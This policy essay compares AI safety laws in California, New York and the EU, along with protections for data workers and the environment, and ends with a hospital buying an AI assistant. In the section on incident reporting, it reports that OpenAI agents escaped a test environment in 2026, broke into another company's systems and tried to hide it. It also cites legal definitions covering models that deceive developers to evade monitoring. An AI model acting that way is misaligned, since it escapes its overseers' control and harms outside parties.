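American states have built their laws on catastrophe. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define catastrophic risk in the same way. A risk has to meet three conditions:

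- It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

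Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the computing threshold, according to CSIS. The true number was probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. The large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. California gives them 15 days to report a critical incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York.

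The requirements that harm come from a single incident and from something a model does exclude more than the 50-person threshold does. The 2024 lawsuit over Sama's moderators alleged serious mental illness in 140 people, well above 50, but their injuries built up over months and no model inflicted them. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, those would be 60 separate incidents. The definition mentions a developer's "development" of a model as well as its use, but it leaves out harm to data workers because its list of qualifying incidents is limited to things a model does.

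Developers may not even have to report every loss of control. They must report one that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happened in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 broke into another company's systems and tried to hide it. But they had started in a test environment, and such a break-in doesn't directly injure anyone, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law required a report.

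Legislators also weakened the bills before passing them. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but the final law only makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protection, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Contractors employ most data workers, so someone at an outsourcing firm who noticed that a model gave useful advice on making a weapon would have less protection than a developer's own employee who noticed the same thing.

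Illinois has since passed a law that requires outside evaluations, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with such laws by October. Congress might replace them all. A House draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty normally means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so depending on the wording, it could cover much more than catastrophes.

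The narrow laws have a practical advantage because a developer can work out in advance whether they apply, and a regulator with a small staff has only a few companies to watch. SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have bound companies that rent out computing power as well as developers, so legislators can write AI safety duties for developers' suppliers too. The bill's purpose was to control who trains dangerous models, and it did not address harm at the data centres.

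### Europe's longer list

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and European officials can add smaller models they consider dangerous. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

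The code names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that developers might consider. The final version, published that July, lists discrimination as one example of a risk that could turn out to be systemic, along with environmental damage, loss of privacy and sexual abuse images.

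Signatories have to analyse the four named risks for every model the code covers. Because of this move, the developer now decides whether its model could cause discrimination on a systemic scale. If it decides the model could not, it has little more to do about that risk.

Europe's reporting rules cover more than its list of named risks. Under the code, developers have ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. Developers in Europe could have to report a single suicide that a model contributed to, whereas 60 separate suicides wouldn't count as a catastrophe in California.

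The Act also imposes duties that depend on what a system is used for, regardless of the size of its model. They apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending, public benefits and medical devices, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that builds such a system must manage its risks, check the training data and make human oversight possible, and the deployer must monitor the system. These duties come closest to the wide definition on deployment and use. But they aren't in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

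The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of the number of victims, and a company can't satisfy it by writing a risk assessment. Seventeen months earlier, sexual images were only an example in a voluntary code. The ban followed the Grok scandal, which showed how quickly one product could generate millions of them.

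### Laws that reach the makers of AI

Article 10 of the AI Act will require companies that build high-risk systems to manage how they label, clean and update their data. Its purpose is to make the data accurate, so it does little to protect the labellers.

Labour law goes further, but mostly doesn't apply across borders. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive makes it easier for people who work through apps to claim employee rights, bans platforms from processing data about their emotional state, and requires a human to make any decision to dismiss them. It covers only work performed in the EU, so it could help a data labeller who gets tasks through a platform in Madrid, but not one in Nairobi. It also does little for the many data workers already employed by outsourcing firms.

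The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, could reach more countries. It put a draft convention on decent work in the platform economy before its conference in June 2026, for the second of two rounds of negotiation. The draft covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides. But ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one couldn't have protected anybody by December.

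The EU's directive on corporate due diligence has the best chance of any law of protecting a moderator in Nairobi. It requires companies to look for serious human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains and to prevent or stop it. A developer covered by it couldn't dismiss working conditions as the contractor's business. But in early 2026 the EU cut the directive back to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, or, for foreign companies, €1.5 billion in sales in the EU. It also dropped a common European rule on compensation for victims. The duties start in July 2029, seven years after Daniel Motaung filed his case against Meta.

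Environmental law mostly requires disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to officials who ask for it. The public has no right to see it. A separate directive makes owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their electricity and water use every year. Those reports cover everything a site does, so they don't show how much of the electricity and water is used for AI.

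| Law or code | Harm it covers | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes involving a model | Developers of the largest models | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds systemic | Developers that sign it | In use, but voluntary |
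| AI Act, high-risk duties | Harm to health, safety and rights from certain uses | Companies that build or deploy the systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, nudification ban | Sexual images made without consent | Companies that offer the apps | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | False self-employment and unfair management by software | Platforms with workers in the EU | National laws due since 2 December |
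| Due diligence directive | Abuse and pollution in supply chains | Very large companies | Starts July 2029 |

### How many countries protect workers and the environment?

Europe is unusual in having such laws. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) examined government policies, including strategies and guidelines as well as laws, in 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Only 39 countries had a policy on protecting workers in connection with AI, although 72 had one on retraining them. Only 36 had a policy on AI's environmental effects, and it was legally binding in just six of those.

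The gap is widest where much of the data work happens. Labour protections appeared in 78% of European countries, 13% of those in Asia and Oceania, 5% of those in Africa and none in the Caribbean. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out only 46% of the labour policies.

Even the figure of 39 probably overstates how many countries protect data workers. In 35 of them the policy covers discrimination by AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal or management, and in 34 it requires employers to be open about managing staff with AI. Both rules protect people whose employers use AI to make decisions about them, but a country can have both and do nothing for people who label violent videos. Uruguay comes closer to protecting data workers, with a 2025 law that gives platform workers minimum pay, limits on hours, accident cover, written reasons for automated decisions and the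 right to bargain collectively.

The index can also understate protection, because it covers policies on AI. A moderator in a country without such a policy may still have an ordinary labour code and a court willing to apply it, as the Kenyan moderators did. The counts are better evidence of what governments think AI policy is for than of how well workers are protected.

A few governments have done more on the environment than ask for information. Vietnam requires new data centres to have a power usage effectiveness below 1.4, though this is an efficiency target and doesn't cap total energy use. Kenya halted a planned data centre that would have needed almost a third of the country's power capacity. That decision was about energy supply and didn't rely on any theory of AI safety.

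### Tools from other industries

Mining companies, clothing brands and coffee importers have faced similar problems for decades and have developed ways to check suppliers they can't easily see. Thomas and colleagues examined four of these methods and asked whether they could work for AI.

| Tool | What it would mean for AI | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, before a project starts | A developer studies the likely effects on workers, communities and nature, and consults them | Facebook's human rights assessment for Myanmar came out in 2018, after the violence it should have warned about |
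| Reporting and audits, while it runs | The company publishes figures on labour and the environment, and auditors check them | Microsoft's sustainability reports acknowledged problems with AI but said very little about specific harms |
| Sustainable investing | Investors favour developers with better records | British regulators warned of sustainability-linked loans with weak terms and easy targets |
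| Certification | An independent body approves the supplier, as Fairtrade does for coffee | A certificate for good working conditions reveals nothing about pollution |

Supplier audits have missed deadly hazards. In August 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a respected labour standard. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. An auditor who visits by appointment can miss even a physical hazard. In a moderation centre, the hazard is the material workers view, and they may have signed agreements not to discuss it. An audit would have to include private interviews, with a written promise from the developer that nobody would be punished for breaking confidentiality.

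Checking for only some harms can make others worse. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a developer that switches to cleaner electricity, which may require more lithium-ion batteries and so more of the cobalt that children mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They propose combining human rights, environmental and social assessments into one "sustainability impact assessment". This is sensible, but a longer form makes it more likely that small companies can't afford to complete it and that large ones hire consultants to do so.

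They also point out that investors traditionally care about labour or pollution only when it might affect profits. A moderator's trauma costs an AI developer almost nothing unless there is a lawsuit or a scandal. So they want governments to set the standards, and public bodies to monitor the harms that companies have no incentive to measure. Environmental impact assessment is a good model because many countries already require developers of big projects to publish their findings and hear from the public. A town could use that process to question plans for a data centre, but there is no similar hearing for people who are about to spend a year labelling violent text.

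### What developers disclose

All these tools need information that developers mostly keep private. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers on 100 questions about how they build and release their models. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the questions were harder and the group of companies was different, so the drop doesn't prove that each company became more secretive.

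Ten of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed no qualifying information about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their main model. Google has published a figure for a median Gemini prompt, but it didn't count because the questions are about training.

The index also covers how much data workers earn, where they live and what protections they have. Disclosure on labour has been poor from the beginning. In the first edition, in 2023, ten developers met on average 17% of the labour criteria, and five met none. Training data in general was still among the most opaque areas in 2025. A high score would show only that a company is open, because one that published a wage of 45 cents an hour would get credit for disclosing it.

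### A hospital buys an assistant

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys an AI assistant that writes up consultations and suggests diagnoses. A large American developer built it from its own general-purpose model. An outsourcing company in Nairobi employed people to outline tumours on scans, rate medical answers and label violent text for the model's filter. In a foreword to the Global Index, Vilas Dhar describes a similar worker, who teaches an AI to recognise tumours but is paid by the task, monitored by software and ranked by a system they can't see.

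Under the narrow definition, nearly all the duties belong to the developer and its regulator.

| Who | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model for weapons knowledge, hacking ability and loss of control, publish a framework, and report critical incidents | Law |
| Data contractor | Keep hazardous test prompts and access to unreleased models secure | Voluntary, or a term in its contract |
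| Hospital | None specific to AI safety | – |
| Regulator | Review incident reports and penalise developers that break the rules | Law |

If the assistant left a penicillin allergy out of a patient's notes and the patient died, this wouldn't be an AI safety failure in the narrow sense, but the law still gives patients some protection. In Europe, software that helps to diagnose disease generally counts as a medical device, so its maker needs evidence that it works. The hospital can also be liable for negligence. New European rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software and medically recognised psychological harm.

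The wide definition adds these duties:

| Who | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Show that the assistant is safe and effective enough for patients | Law on medical devices; AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| Developer | Record the energy used in training | Law in the EU |
| Developer | Publish its energy and water use | Voluntary |
| Developer | Prevent injuries among its contractor's workers | Voluntary; law from July 2029 for the largest companies |
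| Data contractor | Protect its employees' health at work | Law in Kenya, weakly enforced |
| Data contractor | Pay for treatment after a contract ends | Nobody, unless a court orders it |
| Hospital | Check the assistant's notes and be able to work without it | Part of its general legal duty to patients |
| Hospital | Ask how the assistant was made | Voluntary |
| Regulator | Check the product and investigate injuries to patients | Law |
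| Regulator | Connect an injury in Nairobi with the product on sale in Europe | Nobody |

The choice of definition makes little legal difference to patients, because older laws already protect them, but it matters much more to the people in Nairobi. Most of what they would gain from a broader definition is voluntary, several years away or nobody's responsibility. Europe's device regulators, who inspect the software, and Kenya's labour inspectors, who can visit the office, don't have to share their findings with each other.

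A wider view of safety doesn't automatically fill this gap. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, derives four policies from such a view: basic safeguards for critical uses, a reporting system for incidents and near misses, independent panels to check companies' claims, and public investment in tools for oversight. The reporting system is modelled on aviation's confidential database of near misses. It would work well in a hospital, where a doctor who spotted the missing allergy in time could report it and other hospitals could learn from the mistake. But all four policies concern systems that are in use or about to be, and a moderator's injury wouldn't appear in the database unless someone decided it counted as an incident.

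### Where the wide duties stop working

A hospital can't investigate everything that went into its AI assistant. Intel needed more than four years to understand its own supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. A hospital's purchasing office would give up or accept the developer's written answers without checking them.

General-purpose models make the problem harder because thousands of customers share the same upstream work. The people who labelled violent text for the filter weren't working for this hospital and may have finished years before it signed the contract. If each buyer had to trace those workers, thousands of buyers would repeat the same investigation. It makes more sense for the developer to publish the information once and for an independent auditor to check it.

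The burden of some wide duties would also outweigh their benefits. Suppose the hospital uses the assistant for 1,000 consultations a day, each using 0.24 watt-hours, the figure for a median Gemini prompt. Also assume that the model took a year to train in a 100-megawatt data centre and answers 2.5 billion prompts a day for a year.

1. **Use:** 365,000 consultations × 0.24 watt-hours = about 88 kilowatt-hours a year.
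2. **Share of training:** 876 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 912.5 billion prompts = 0.96 watt-hours each, or about 350 kilowatt-hours for the hospital.
3. **Total:** about 438 kilowatt-hours a year.

That is roughly what one or two household fridges use. Medical notes are long, so the real figure might be ten times higher, but that would still be tiny beside the hospital's heating and lighting. Making the hospital audit this electricity would waste its time. The duty belongs with the developer and the data centre's owner, who control the total, and with the authorities that decide how much water or power a site may take.

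Indirect harms are even harder for the hospital to assess. It would be unreasonable to require it to predict whether its purchase will weaken public trust in doctors or help a few companies dominate medicine. Those are questions for governments and competition authorities.

### What a buyer can ask for

The hospital still has some influence through its contract. In another foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes that most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters, and that adoption builds up through many separate choices about software and suppliers. Public bodies in the EU may consider social and environmental conditions when they make these purchases. In 2012 the EU's highest court accepted that fair trade could count in a bid's favour when a Dutch province was choosing coffee for its vending machines, but the province couldn't insist on a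 particular label without accepting equivalent proof.

The condition has to concern the product being bought. A hospital could favour a developer that limits how long workers on this model look at disturbing material, but it couldn't demand that the company treat workers well in the rest of its business. If other customers use the same model, the hospital and the developer might argue about which work the condition covers.

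A realistic contract would ask for a few things the developer already knows or could easily find out:

- which companies did the data work, and in which countries
- the maximum daily exposure to violent or sexual material
- whether workers can refuse a task, and how long they can get treatment after they leave
- where the assistant will run, and whether those data centres meet local limits on water and noise

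Thomas and colleagues note that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 already recommended in 2022 that data labellers have the right to refuse a task. The recommendation was voluntary, however, and didn't cover miners or hardware workers.

One hospital is too small a customer to change how a developer treats its contractors, and might receive fewer bids if it tried. A national health service or a group of hospitals that buy together would have a better chance, and could share the cost of checking the answers. If the contract let buyers cancel as soon as they found abuse, the developer might drop the contractor, as Meta did with Sama, and the workers would lose their jobs for having spoken up. A better clause would give the developer a deadline to fix the problem and pay for treatment, and let buyers cancel only if it refused.
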